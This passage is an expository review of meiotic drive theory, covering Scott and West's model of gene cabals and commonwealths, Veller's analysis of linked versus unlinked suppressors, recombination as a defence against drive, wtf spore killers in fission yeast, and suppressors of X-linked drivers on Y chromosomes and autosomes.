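The formula treats the spread of each new variant as instantaneous. Scott and West also solved the model without this shortcut, following the frequencies generation by generation, and the averages were close. For that check they gave each genome a million genes, set both rates at one in 100 billion per gene per generation, and used the costs from the second example. A distorter with k = 0.5 then costs its carriers a quarter of their offspring, well above the 10% cost of suppression. With those rates, the formula gives the following for cabals of different sizes:

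| Cabal's share of genes θ | Generations between new distorters | Generations until the suppressor appears | Share of time distorted | Average distortion for k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 million | about 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 million | about 104,000 | 4% | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 250,000 | about 167,000 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 100% | 0.5 |

A larger commonwealth suppresses distortion more reliably because more genes can produce suppressors, so a suppressor arises sooner relative to the rate at which the cabal produces distorters. The suppressor is no more effective and spreads no faster than it would in a smaller commonwealth. A commonwealth with 96% of the genes keeps the trait undistorted 96% of the time, but one with 60% does so only a third of the time, so a bare majority offers little protection.

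The averages also hide how unevenly the losses fall over time. With θ = 0.04, the population loses about 1% of its offspring on average, but it loses 25% for about 104,000 generations and then nothing for more than two million. The absolute times depend entirely on the assumed mutation rates. If both rates were a thousand times higher, the 25% loss would last about a hundred generations.

The size of the majority doesn't matter for distorters too weak to provoke suppression. With the same costs, a distorter with k = 0.15 takes 7.5% of its carriers' offspring and meets no suppressor, so the average distortion is 0.15 for any θ. When θ is 0.04, that is about seven times the average for the k = 0.5 distorter. Over a long enough period, a mild distorter that lasts can do more damage than a severe one that the commonwealth removes.

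### How large real cabals are

Scott and West estimated the size of some cabals as the share of the genome's genes that would favour a distortion. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the genes on the Y chromosome, which would gain from a surplus of sons, make up about 0.1%. In women, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4%. These are the genes on the X chromosomes and those outside the cell nucleus, which only mothers pass on. In the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, plasmid genes average about 3.6%, though the share varies between strains.

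The formula gives small averages for all these shares. However, counting genes is a crude way to estimate the supply of mutations, because it treats every gene as equally likely to produce a distorter or a suppressor. A short stretch of the Y chromosome that already interferes with sperm might contribute more to the cabal than hundreds of ordinary genes.

θ cannot exceed one half, because Scott and West define the individual's interest as that of the majority of its genes. If more than half of the genome favoured a different trait value, that value would become the individual's best. Their result that the majority generally prevails is therefore about how often it prevails, and by how much.

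### Several distorters at once

The formula assumes that the population deals with one distorter before the next appears. This assumption fails when the cabal is large, and several distorters may be present at once. Scott and West simulated this case in a population of 2,000 individuals with random mutations over 30,000 generations, and averaged the results of 36 runs. Suppression reduced fitness by 0.01, distorters had a strength of 0.5, and each individual's strongest unsuppressed distorter determined that individual's trait.

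The outcome then depends on how the distorters and suppressors interact, so they modelled two extremes. Any active suppressor works against low-sophistication distorters, but only at half strength against those it did not evolve to stop. Each surplus distorter also harms its carrier as much as the distortion does. Only a dedicated suppressor works against a high-sophistication distorter, and each surplus distorter does 60% as much harm. High-sophistication distorters arise half as often, because mutation should be less likely to produce a more complex gene.

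When the cabal held a tenth of the genome, average distortion was small for either type of distorter, and genome size had little effect on it. When the cabal held half, the effect of genome size depended on the type. Low-sophistication distorters interfered with one another, so larger genomes, in which more of them coexisted, had less distortion. High-sophistication distorters reinforced one another, so larger genomes had more. The formula therefore understates the problem when a large cabal contains sophisticated distorters. Scott and West considered this case unlikely because real cabals are much smaller and known distorters are typically single genes, or genes that do not reinforce one another. Complex adaptations, by contrast, usually depend on many cooperating genes in the commonwealth.

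In the last set of simulations, the strengths of distorters and suppressors could also evolve. Unsuppressed distorters grew towards their target strength and so were removed faster, which left fewer of them to overlap. The average moved back towards the formula.

### Cheap, complete and available suppression

The argument that suppression barely reduces fitness rests mainly on how silencing works. Scott and West point to *Nmy*, a gene in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* that suppresses a sex-ratio distorter called *Dox*. *Nmy* uses machinery that cells already have to destroy the messenger RNA for the distorter's protein. A negligible loss of fitness is plausible, but it is an inference from the mechanism of one well-studied suppressor.

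Research on transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome, has the same gap. *Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution* calls the host's loss of fitness from suppression "difficult to determine". In its simulations, an individual loses about a millionth of its fitness by halving a transposon's copying rate. With a loss that small, almost every distorter would be suppressed. With the loss of 0.15 in Scott and West's illustration, a distorter could permanently take a seventh of the population's offspring. Which of these situations a population is in depends on the size of the loss, and few measurements of it exist.

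Scott and West's simulations with variable strengths include partial suppressors, but assume that the fitness loss a suppressor causes its carrier falls in proportion to its strength. If that loss is mostly fixed, weak suppressors fare much worse. In the illustrative case, a suppressor that halves the harm of the k = 0.4 distorter saves its carrier about 11% of its offspring, so it disappears if it still causes a 15% loss. No distorter that can spread in that case causes a loss of more than about 29%, so halving the harm would never make up for a fixed loss of 15%. To spread, an imperfect suppressor would therefore need to cause a smaller fixed loss than a complete one.

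The availability of suppressing mutations has the largest effect on the formula's result. The average distortion of 0.02 for a 4% cabal assumes that a commonwealth gene is as likely to produce the right suppressor as a cabal gene is to produce a distorter. If suppressing mutations are ten times rarer per gene, the average distortion rises to 0.21. If they are 24 times rarer, their rarity cancels the commonwealth's advantage of 24 genes to one, and the trait is always distorted.

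Biologists have no general estimate of this ratio, but there is some reason to expect it to be favourable. Presgraves and colleagues note that suppressors often derive from the drivers they silence. *Nmy*, for instance, is a rearranged copy of *Dox* that produces small RNAs matching the *Dox* sequence. Some suppressors of spore killers in yeast are copies of the killer gene that keep its antidote but have lost its poison. A genome with a distorter therefore already contains the raw material for silencing it, and a copy can land almost anywhere. The size of the commonwealth then matters mainly because it determines how much of the genome is a place where selection would favour the copy. The number of genes that could independently give rise to a suppressor matters less.

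Chance also affects whether a suppressor is available. The derivation assumes that every advantageous suppressor succeeds at its first appearance, but by Haldane's approximation a new variant's chance of survival is only about twice its advantage. For the k = 0.5 distorter in the table, this does the commonwealth little harm, because a new suppressor gains 20% per generation and a new distorter only 12.5%. Just above the threshold, at k = 0.21, a new distorter gains about 8% per generation and its suppressor about 0.6%, so a new copy of the distorter is roughly fifteen times more likely to survive than a new copy of the suppressor. Adjusting the formula for this, with θ = 0.04, raises the average distortion from below 0.01 to about 0.13. The chance loss of new suppressors mattered little in Scott and West's simulations of many genes, because once a gene had become able to suppress, about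 four new suppressing copies appeared every generation among the 4,000 copies in the population.

Scott and West expect that little distortion will usually remain, and they cite sex-ratio distorters in fruit flies as consistent with this. They do not claim that substantial distortion never evolves. Their models make a good case that strong distorters are vulnerable and that small cabals are at a disadvantage, but the amount of distortion that remains depends on costs and mutation rates that they had to assume.

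### Drivers that distort no trait

Scott and West exclude drivers such as Segregation Distorter because these drivers gain without pulling traits away from what is best for the individual.

Excluding these drivers makes sense if the question is why organisms are well adapted, but it leaves most of the drivers described so far outside the formula. θ has no clear meaning for them. A sex-ratio distorter has a fixed cabal, since the same genes gain from extra daughters whichever of them causes the distortion. But a driver that only kills rival sperm could arise on any chromosome, and the genes that share its gain are whichever ones are close to it.

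Suppression of such drivers does evolve. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread suppression of the driver that Scott and West used as their example. But suppression has to evolve either through the weaker, delayed advantage that Veller calculated for unlinked genes, or through genes near the driver, which lose or gain directly from biased transmission. The number of unlinked genes therefore has to be weighed against how much each linked gene stands to lose or gain, and Veller found that the balance shifts towards the linked genes when suppression itself reduces fitness.

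## Linked suppressors and the number of chromosomes

In Veller's example, a new suppressor on another chromosome has a 1 in 400 chance of becoming established, while one right beside the driver has an average chance of 1 in 40. Veller calls the linked suppressor's stake "partisan" and that of unlinked genes "parliamentary". A species with many chromosomes might still get most of its suppressors from unlinked genes, because far more genes are unlinked to a given driver than linked to it. How many chromosomes that takes depends on the strength of the drive and, to a surprising degree, on how much suppression reduces fitness.

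### A suppressor beside the driver

The running example has a drive strength δ of 0.05 and a driver cost s of 0.1. The driver makes up half of all copies of its gene, and average fitness is 0.975. Suppose a suppressor arises within the driver's own gene, or so close to it that recombination almost never separates the two. As before, one copy restores equal transmission and has no other effect. Whether the suppressor spreads now depends on which variant of the gene it arises beside.

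With probability p, the suppressor arises beside the driver. That copy of the driver stops driving but remains just as harmful to individuals with two copies. Biased transmission lets a thousand ordinary driver copies leave 975 descendants, as many as a thousand average copies of the gene, so the driver's frequency holds steady. A thousand copies that no longer drive would leave only 950, so the suppressed copy declines in frequency by about 2.5% each generation and almost certainly disappears.

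With probability 1 − p, the suppressor arises beside the rival variant. Its carriers then never have two driver copies, so their fitness is 1, and they pass the suppressor on at the normal rate. A thousand copies leave a thousand descendants, compared with the average of 975. The suppressor's advantage is therefore about p²s, or 0.025, and its chance of establishment is about twice that, or 0.05.

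Averaging the two cases gives a chance of 2p²(1 − p)s, which is 0.025 in the example. For an unlinked suppressor, the chance is 4p²(1 − p)δs, or 0.0025. The ratio of the unlinked chance to the linked one is 2δ, or one tenth here. Veller found the same ratio when individuals with one copy of each variant are the fittest.

In the formula, a more harmful driver leaves the ratio of the two chances unchanged, while stronger drive favours the unlinked suppressor. If s doubles to 0.2 while δ stays at 0.05, the driver settles at a quarter of all copies. The linked suppressor's chance becomes 0.019 and the unlinked one's 0.0019, so the ratio is still one tenth. If δ then doubles to 0.1, the chances are 0.05 and 0.01, and the ratio rises to one fifth. Both results contradict the natural idea that a linked suppressor gains by escaping drive and an unlinked one by avoiding the driver's harm, which would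 make stronger drive favour linked suppressors and greater harm favour unlinked ones.

This is because both suppressors gain by being inherited with the healthier variant. The linked suppressor has this association from the start, however strong the drive is. The unlinked suppressor creates it by stopping drive, so its association is stronger when drive is stronger. The driver's harm increases the value of the association by the same factor for both, so it cancels out of the ratio.

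A tightly linked suppressor has the better chance whenever δ is below 1/2. Most drivers act in only one sex, so their average drive strength over both sexes cannot exceed 1/2, even if they reach every offspring of parents of that sex. But the formulas assume weak drive, so they are only a rough guide near that limit.

### How close a suppressor must be

The advantage of linkage lasts only while the suppressor stays beside the rival variant. In the example, a suppressor is fairly safe from chance loss once it has about 1/(2 × 0.025), or 20, copies, and a successful one takes roughly 20 generations to reach that number. If the recombination fraction r between the suppressor and the rival variant is well below 0.05, recombination is unlikely to separate them in that time, and the suppressor does about as well as a perfectly linked one.

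With looser linkage, recombination soon erases the suppressor's initial association, whether with the driver or its rival. The suppressor then depends on the association that it creates by stopping drive, as an unlinked suppressor does. That association lasts longer when r is small, so the chance of establishment is about 2p²(1 − p)δs/r:

| Recombination fraction r | Chance that a new suppressor becomes established |
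|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.025, or 1 in 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.0125, or 1 in 80 |
| 0.25 | 0.005, or 1 in 200 |
| 0.5 (unlinked) | 0.0025, or 1 in 400 |

A driver's position on its chromosome therefore matters. A driver in the middle has close neighbours on both sides and is at most half a chromosome from any other gene there, while a driver at one end has close neighbours on only one side. In Veller's simulations, linked suppressors had a better chance, on average, against central drivers. Some drivers are centromeres, the sites where the cell attaches the fibres that pull chromosomes apart. The result predicts faster suppression of these drivers in species whose centromeres are near the middle of their chromosomes.

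### When the unlinked majority outweighs the linked minority

To compare the two sources of suppressors, suppose that the genome consists of n equally long chromosomes without crossing over, meaning that paired chromosomes do not swap stretches of DNA. Every gene on the driver's chromosome is then perfectly linked to it. If suppressing mutations are equally likely everywhere, the driver's chromosome produces successful suppressors in proportion to 2p²(1 − p)s. The other n − 1 chromosomes together produce them in proportion to (n − 1) × 4p²(1 − p)δs. Unlinked suppression is the likelier source when 2(n − 1)δ is above 1, or

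n > 1 + 1/(2δ).

In the example, each chromosome other than the driver's own supplies a tenth as many successful suppressors as the driver's does. The threshold is therefore 11 chromosomes, where linked and unlinked suppressors are equally likely. With 23 chromosomes, as in humans, about 69% of successful suppressors would be unlinked, and with four, about 23%. If δ is 0.5, three chromosomes are enough to make unlinked suppressors more likely than linked ones.

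Real chromosomes differ in length, which makes two randomly chosen genes more likely to be on the same chromosome and so raises the threshold. If one of 11 chromosomes holds half of the genome and the other ten hold 5% each, the unlinked share of successful suppressors falls from 50% to about 21%.

Crossing over has the opposite effect, because many genes on the driver's chromosome are then only loosely linked to it. Veller simulated suppressors at a range of distances from the driver and used the results to estimate the unlinked share for genomes with different numbers of chromosomes. When suppressors did not themselves reduce fitness, a few chromosomes were enough in most of the cases he examined, although weak drive could still require many. For the running example, joining the two formulas for linked suppressors where they meet gives a rough estimate. If the driver is in the middle of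 a chromosome that averages one crossover per egg or sperm, a suppressor elsewhere on that chromosome has an average chance of about 0.01. That is four times the unlinked chance, so the two sources would be equally likely with about five chromosomes, compared with 11 without crossing over.

These figures concern where successful suppressors come from, not how quickly a population gets one. Dividing the same genome among more chromosomes makes a larger share of it unlinked to any given driver, but slows suppression. In the example without crossing over, a suppressor at a random place in the genome succeeds with a probability of about 0.008 with four chromosomes and 0.0035 with 23. With more chromosomes, the unlinked majority contributes a larger share of successful suppressors only because the genome has fewer places where a suppressor would be strongly favoured. Drive need not be rarer in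 species with few chromosomes, however, because genes close to a driver can also gain by strengthening it.

### What happens when suppression is costly

The comparison changes greatly if the suppressor harms its carriers. Scott and West's suppressor could spread despite reducing offspring by 15%, because it saved its carrier from a larger loss. In Veller's model, a suppressor that lowers every carrier's fitness by a fixed amount c spreads only if its advantage exceeds c, and the advantages calculated above are small.

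For the running example, that gives two thresholds. A tightly linked suppressor beside the rival variant can spread if c is below p²s, or 0.025. An unlinked suppressor can spread only if c is below 2p²(1 − p)δs, or 0.00125. At a cost of 0.01, therefore, only linked suppressors can spread:

| Cost of suppression c | Chance if tightly linked | Chance if unlinked | Number of chromosomes at which the sources are equal, without crossing over |
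|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 11 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0245 | 0.0015 | about 17 |
| 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.0005 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0 | none |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | no suppression |

A fitness reduction of 0.001, or one offspring in a thousand, has almost no effect on a linked suppressor but cuts an unlinked suppressor's chance by four fifths. It would be very hard to detect in an experiment, yet it raises the threshold from 11 chromosomes to 49. With a reduction of 0.01, the number of chromosomes no longer matters, because no unlinked gene can supply a suppressor. Only genes within a recombination fraction of roughly 0.06 can.

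Strong drive narrows the range of fitness costs that exclude only unlinked suppressors. If δ is 0.5 and the driver kills every individual with two copies, the cost thresholds are roughly 0.25 for linked and 0.125 for unlinked suppressors, so they differ by a factor of two instead of twenty. Most known drivers are strong, so costs may matter less for them than for weak drive that no one has noticed.

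Veller assumed that a suppressor lowers fitness by the same amount wherever in the genome it arises, which may not be true. Segregation Distorter in fruit flies destroys sperm whose second chromosome carries many copies of a repeated DNA sequence called *Responder*. A second chromosome without the driver can resist it by losing most of these repeats, and this resistance is linked because *Responder* and the driver are on the same chromosome. Chang and colleagues suggest that losing the repeats may itself lower fitness. In the North American population they surveyed, few chromosomes had lost most of their repeats, while suppressors elsewhere in the genome were common. If their explanation is right, linked resistance lowers fitness more in this case, which favours suppressors elsewhere in the genome.

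### Where suppressing mutations arise

The thresholds also assume that suppressing mutations are equally likely everywhere in the genome. If they arise ten times as often on the driver's chromosome as on any other, the number of chromosomes needed for suppression to be more likely to come from an unlinked mutation than a linked one rises from 11 to 101, even without a fitness cost.

RNA interference, the process by which small RNAs from *Nmy* silence the driver *Dox*, can create such a bias. The rival version of the driver's stretch of chromosome is a likely source of RNAs that match the driver. Maize seems to provide an example. The driving form of chromosome 10 depends on *Kindr*, a cluster of genes for proteins that pull chromosomes along the cell's fibres. Presgraves and colleagues describe six truncated copies of *Kindr*, called *pseudo-Kindr*, on some ordinary chromosomes. These copies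 produce small RNAs that may silence the driver's genes, though the evidence that this happens in nature is incomplete.

But RNA interference does not always produce linked suppressors. *Dox* is on the X chromosome, while *Nmy* is on chromosome 3, because it arose when a cell copied RNA from *Dox* back into DNA and the copy landed there. A suppressor of *Dox* on the X would be at a disadvantage, because it would stop its own chromosome from reaching more than half of the offspring. If an X chromosome drives against a Y that has lost most of its genes, suppressors have to come mainly from the other chromosomes, though the Y might still escape by losing the sequence that the driver attacks.

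Gene drives that scientists engineer to spread through wild populations provide a clearer case of linked resistance. Many recognise a particular DNA sequence on the rival chromosome. A mutation in that sequence can block the drive, and it necessarily arises at the site the drive targets.

Centromeres probably create the opposite bias, toward unlinked suppressors. A centromere can drive by attaching more strongly to the fibres that pull chromosomes into the egg, and changes in the proteins that bind centromeres could counteract this. Only a few genes encode those proteins, but any centromere could start to drive. With n equally long chromosomes, a given protein gene has only about a 1 in n chance of being on the driving chromosome, so suppression would usually be unlinked even when selection for it is weak. Presgraves and colleagues report strong indications of this kind of suppression in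 monkeyflowers.

### Linked genes that strengthen the driver

Linkage can also favor mutations that strengthen the driver. Suppose a mutation next to the driver doubles the drive strength in the running example, so that carriers with one driver copy pass it to 55% of their offspring instead of 52.5%. Of 1,000 ordinary driver copies, the 500 in individuals with two copies leave 450 descendants, and the other 500 leave 525, for a total of 975. With the enhancer, those in the second group leave 550, and the total is 1,000.

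A suppressor has the same advantage, about 0.025, when it arises beside the rival variant. Since the driver and its rival are equally common here, a tightly linked mutation that doubles the drive has the same average chance of establishment, 1 in 40, as one that stops it. If the enhancer becomes established, δ rises to 0.1, which equals s, and the driver heads towards taking over the population, which would lower average fitness from 0.975 to 0.9.

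An unlinked enhancer instead falls in frequency by a proportion of about 0.00125 each generation, because it makes its own copies accompany the driver more often than chance predicts, and they end up in less healthy offspring. The same change in transmission can therefore help or harm the gene that causes it, depending on where that gene is.

Theorists had worked out this pattern by the mid-1970s. In 1973, Prout, Bundgaard and Bryant published the first formal model of a gene that controls the intensity of drive. Its simplest version assumed that drive was at its maximum unless suppressed, which left no room for enhancers. Hartl (1975), in *Modifier theory and meiotic drive*, studied drivers that kill individuals with two copies. He found that rare suppressors always increase, while enhancers increase only if they are linked tightly enough to the driver, and otherwise disappear. Thomson and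 Feldman (1976), in *Population genetics of modifiers of meiotic drive*, analysed a more general model. In the same year, Liberman showed that equal transmission is not stable against linked modifiers. Together, these results showed that selection can favour linked genes that distort transmission, as well as linked genes that restore equality. Which kind spreads depends on the variant it arises beside, so Liberman's result is compatible with strong selection for linked suppressors.

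Segregation Distorter has acquired at least three known enhancers of this kind, *E(SD)*, *M(SD)* and *St(SD)*, on particular driving chromosomes, and drive is weaker when any of them is missing. The driver also has to remain linked to a version of *Responder* with few repeats. If recombination joins it to a version with many repeats, the driver destroys the sperm that carry it. Presgraves and colleagues call such combinations "suicide" haplotypes.

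Driving chromosomes often carry inversions, which are stretches of DNA in reversed order. When only one chromosome of a pair has an inversion, recombination in that region rarely produces working chromosomes. An inversion can therefore spread with a driver by keeping the driver together with its enhancers and an insensitive target. The driving chromosomes of maize, house mice and the fungus *Neurospora* have also acquired inversions, and the mouse *t*-haplotype has five. This repeated pattern supports the theory better than the Segregation Distorter chromosome alone could, but it does not show the order in which the parts came together.

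The lack of recombination between the X and Y may also help explain why biologists have found more than 20 independent drivers on the sex chromosomes of *Drosophila* species but only one on the other chromosomes. Recombination cannot put a driver on the X onto the same chromosome as its target on the Y, where the driver would destroy its own sperm. Presgraves and colleagues caution that part of the difference arises because a distorted sex ratio is easy to notice.

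Inversions make the driver's cabal larger, because every gene within the inverted region is inherited with the driver for as long as the inversion lasts. In maize, the driving version of chromosome 10 differs in structure from the ordinary version across about 100 million DNA letters. However, natural selection removes harmful mutations less effectively when recombination cannot separate them from their neighbours. Such mutations accumulate on driving chromosomes and can make the driver more harmful to its carriers. This partly limits the driver's success. It also makes the driver's original harm hard to measure, because researchers cannot easily separate it from the harm the mutations cause.

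### Recombination as a general defence

A suppressor that silences one driver does nothing against an unrelated one. If drivers arise repeatedly, selection might also favour changes in meiosis that make drive less effective wherever it occurs. *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive* (Haig and Grafen, 1991) proposes recombination as such a defence.

Some drivers consist of several parts, such as Segregation Distorter and its insensitive target, and recombination can separate those parts. A gene on another chromosome can therefore gain by increasing recombination and disrupting a harmful driver, while a gene linked to the driver can gain by reducing recombination and keeping the parts together.

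Second, recombination makes it uncertain which variants will compete at each step of meiosis. Before the first of the two divisions in female meiosis, each chromosome consists of two identical copies joined at the centromere. Without a crossover between the driver and the centromere, both copies of one chromosome carry the driver and both copies of its partner carry the rival variant. The first division separates the two variants, so the driver can gain by biasing that division towards the egg. After a single crossover between the driver and the centromere, each chromosome has one copy with the driver and one with its rival. The first division can then favour neither variant, so the driver can gain only in the second.

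Brandvain and Coop (2011), in *Scrambling eggs*, built this into a model of how recombination rates evolve. Suppose that a driver always wins when it can compete, and that there is a 25% chance of a crossover that changes whether it can. A driver that acts in the first division can compete unless this crossover happens, so it reaches all the eggs in three quarters of cases and half in the rest, or 87.5% overall. If the chance of the crossover rises to 35%, the driver's share falls to 82.5%. A driver that acts in the second division can compete only if the crossover happens, so the same increase raises its share from 62.5% to 67.5%. More recombination therefore protects only against drivers that act in the first division.

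In an extreme case, a first-division driver works in both sexes and kills everyone with two copies. If the crossover chance is 0.25, the driver settles at a frequency of 75%, and 56% of newborns die. If the chance is 0.35, it settles at 65%, and 42% of newborns die.

An unlinked gene that weakens drive by changing the crossover rate benefits in the same way as Veller's suppressor, through a negative association with the driver. When drive and selection are weak and the driver acts in both sexes, this association again levels off at about twice what one generation produces. If the driver acts only in females, the association is a third as large in sperm as in eggs, because males inherit it from their mothers without adding to it.

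However, the gain per generation is likely to be small. In the example above, one copy of a variant that raises the crossover chance by 0.05 would cut the drive strength from 0.75 to 0.70, a fifteenth of the total. If an unlinked modifier's advantage is roughly proportional to the drive it removes, as Veller found for partial suppressors, even a small reduction in fitness could stop it from spreading. Crossovers very close to centromeres do seem to be harmful, since they can cause errors that leave eggs with the wrong number of chromosomes. But a variant that raises recombination throughout the genome could work against drivers on many chromosomes at once, and the model includes its effect on only one.

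Haig reached the opposite conclusion in a 2010 model, in which unlinked genes gained by making drive more effective. The models differ in how the driver does harm. In Brandvain and Coop's model, it lowers the survival of the individual that inherits it, whereas in Haig's, a mother's fertility depends on which variants are together in the products of her first meiotic division. A change in recombination that avoids damaging combinations makes her more fertile and so benefits the gene responsible, but it also makes the driver more common. The unlinked majority of genes can therefore benefit in the short run from a change that spreads the driver and later harms the population. Brandvain and Coop say the choice of model depends on how female drivers cause harm.

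Linkage to the driver reverses the selection on recombination in Brandvain and Coop's model. A modifier right beside the driver gains if it strengthens drive, while one beside the rival variant gains if it weakens drive, just as an unlinked one does:

| When the driver acts | Change that selection favours in a modifier that is unlinked or beside the rival variant | Change that selection favours in a modifier beside the driver |
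|---|---|---|
| First division | more recombination in females | less recombination in females |
| Second division | less recombination in females | more recombination in females |

Maize fits the last cell of the table. Its driving chromosome 10 acts in the second division, and part of the driving complex increases drive by altering recombination between itself and the centromere.

Brandvain and Coop suggested that drive might also explain why females recombine more than males in many animal species, especially near centromeres. Many gene variants that affect recombination in one sex have no effect, or the opposite effect, in the other, so the two rates can evolve separately. But the pattern of higher female recombination has exceptions, including marsupials and newts, and there are other possible explanations for it. For example, in species whose eggs remain paused in meiosis for years,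 extra crossovers may help hold chromosomes together.

Even if drive is responsible, the direction of the difference does not show which genes caused it. Unlinked genes that weaken first-division drivers would raise female recombination, but so would genes that sit beside second-division drivers and strengthen those drivers. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know where the genes that raised recombination are and which drivers were present when those genes spread.

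## Suppressors that gain at others' expense, and conflicts without a majority

Genes linked to a driver or its rival have a partisan stake because they tend to be inherited with one or the other. A suppressor on another chromosome can have one too if it protects only the spores or sperm that carry it, because it then gains whenever the others die. Sex chromosomes and genes that only mothers pass on have stakes because of how offspring inherit them. Suppression ends the distortion if the suppressor's gain depends on restoring fair transmission, but if the suppressor takes the driver's place, part of the distortion remains and benefits a different gene.

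### An antidote without the poison

When two cells of the fission yeast *Schizosaccharomyces pombe* mate, they form a cell with two sets of chromosomes, which divides by meiosis into four spores inside a sac. The standard laboratory strain has 25 genes in the *wtf* family, some of which no longer work. Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders (2018), in *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver*, showed that one of them, *wtf13*, is a spore killer. The cell makes two proteins from it, a shorter poison that reaches every spore and a longer antidote that stays in the spores that carry *wtf13*.

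Researchers inserted *wtf13* into *S. kambucha*, a close relative of the standard strain, and mated it with cells that lacked the gene. Of the viable spores, 97% inherited *wtf13*. A dye that enters only dead cells showed two live and two dead spores in 86% of the 58 sacs they stained. Tests with versions of the gene that made only one of its two proteins confirmed that the shorter protein kills spores and the longer one protects them.

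A related gene, *wtf18*, makes only an antidote-like protein. The version in the standard genome does not stop *wtf13*, but *wtf18-2*, a version that arose by chance in some laboratory stocks, does. The last stretch of *wtf18-2* is identical to *wtf13*'s, probably because a cell copied it from one gene to the other. Changing the protein at a single position in this stretch abolished suppression, so *wtf18-2* seems to work by mimicking the driver's own antidote.

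In one cross, *wtf13* and *wtf18-2* were at the same position on paired chromosomes. Fertility was normal and about half of the spores inherited each gene, as expected if *wtf18-2* only restored Mendel's rule. But every spore inherited one gene or the other, and therefore an antidote, so the cross could not show what happens to spores that have neither.

For that, Bravo Núñez and colleagues used the genes' natural positions in *S. pombe*, on the same chromosome with a recombination fraction of 0.28. The parent cells had one chromosome with both genes and one with neither. The table compares the 406 surviving spores with what the recombination fraction predicts, if the poison kills every unprotected spore:

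| Genes in the spore | Expected if *wtf18-2* protects all spores | Expected if it protects only its carriers | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 146 | 228 | 213 |
| *wtf13* only | 57 | 89 | 82 |
| *wtf18-2* only | 57 | 89 | 85 |
| neither | 146 | 0 | 26 |

Spores with neither gene were eight times rarer than spores with both, so *wtf18-2* protects only the spores that carry it. A few unprotected spores survived. Some also survive without the suppressor, when 87% of spores in this strain carry *wtf13*. With the suppressor present, 72.7% of surviving spores carried *wtf13* and 73.4% carried *wtf18-2*, so the suppressor cut the driver's advantage and gained a nearly equal one. Tagged copies of the two genes on different chromosomes gave similar results, so the suppressor's gain does not depend on linkage.

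### What the dead spores are worth to the suppressor

Suppose the driver and the suppressor are unlinked, a cell has one copy of each, and the poison kills every unprotected spore. Of 100 spores, 25 have both genes, 25 have only the driver, 25 only the suppressor and 25 neither.

| | Survivors | Survivors with the driver | Survivors with the suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor has no effect | 50 | 50 (100%) | 25 (50%) |
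| Suppressor protects only its carriers | 75 | 50 (67%) | 50 (67%) |
| Suppressor protects every spore | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) |

Either kind of suppression doubles the number of surviving spores with the suppressor, from 25 to 50. This gain is immediate and large, unlike the delayed gain in Veller's model, because spore killing destroys half of the carrier's spores, including half the copies of any unlinked gene.

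The suppressor that protects only its carriers is in 67% of the surviving spores instead of 50%, only because 25 other spores have died. That larger share matters if spores from one sac compete with one another, for instance for nearby food. If they compete with spores from the whole population, a rare suppressor spreads equally fast whether it protects only its carriers or every spore. The difference in speed grows as the suppressor becomes common, because protecting every spore also saves more copies of the rival variant of the suppressor's own gene.

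Other genes do better with a suppressor that protects all spores than with one that protects only the spores that inherit it. A given variant of an unlinked gene has 50 copies among 100 surviving spores in the first case, but only about 37 among 75 in the second. *Nmy*, the suppressor of the fruit fly driver *Dox*, also rescues sperm that do not inherit it.

The yeast suppressor's advantage still depends on the driver. In cells without *wtf13*, half of the spores inherited *wtf18-2*, which lowered fertility in *S. kambucha* but not in *S. pombe*. The suppressor comes closest to taking the driver's place when it is paired with a version of *wtf13* that makes only the poison. In one such cross, 96% of the viable spores inherited *wtf18-2*.

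The standard *S. pombe* genome has 12 intact antidote-like *wtf* genes and four that look capable of driving. This fits the idea that antidote-only genes are former drivers, but does not establish it. The evidence for how *wtf18-2* protects spores is strong, but nobody has observed the allele spreading in nature. It arose during routine laboratory crosses, and its advantage appears only when a strain with the driver mates with one that lacks it. Population studies suggest that different *S. pombe* strains rarely mate with each other.

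### Suppressors on the Y chromosome

Some suppressors on sex chromosomes benefit from stopping a driver in a way that suppressors on the other chromosomes, the autosomes, do not. When an X-linked driver kills Y-bearing sperm, a Y chromosome that resists it saves itself. An autosomal suppressor is passed to half of the offspring whatever their sex, so it has to benefit in another way.

Scott and West describe two ways an X-linked driver harms autosomal genes. It can reduce fertility by killing sperm, and it produces a surplus of daughters when sons are the scarcer sex. Every newborn has one father and one mother, so if 42 of every 100 newborns are male, those 42 males together leave as many offspring as the 58 females. The average son then has 58/42, or 1.38, times as many offspring as the average daughter, so an autosomal gene gains if its carrier has more sons.

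The table gives a rare suppressor's advantage per generation when the driver's carriers father 90% daughters. It assumes that one copy of the suppressor restores an even sex ratio, that neither gene lowers fertility, and that the driver is equally common throughout.

| Males with the driver | Male share of newborns | Advantage of a Y-linked suppressor | Advantage of an autosomal suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
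| 20% | 42% | 19% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 30% | 67% | 12% |
| 80% | 18% | 178% | 54% |

The Y-linked suppressor's advantage is larger throughout, but the gap narrows as males become scarce. If carriers of the driver also have a fifth fewer offspring, the autosomal suppressor's advantage in the first row rises from 1.4% to about 3.2%, while the Y-linked suppressor's barely changes. There are also far more genes on the autosomes than on the Y. Scott and West report that biologists have found suppressors on both the Y and the autosomes in most species with an X-linked driver.

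A resistant Y makes transmission fair, but its gain doesn't depend on fairness. A Y that killed X-bearing sperm would spread even faster than one that only survived. Presgraves and colleagues describe such driving Y chromosomes in at least five lineages of rodents. In these lineages, a variant of the X called X\* makes its carriers develop as females even when they have a Y. This offsets the surplus of males but doesn't remove the Y's advantage among sperm.

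In the fruit fly *Drosophila affinis*, having no Y at all can be a defence against a driving X. The driving X often causes males to make sperm without a sex chromosome, which produce sons with an X from their mother and no Y. If that X is a driving one, these sons father too many sons, so the absence of a Y gains the advantage that the driver had. This can happen only in species whose males are fertile without a Y.

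### Male sterility and the genes that restore pollen

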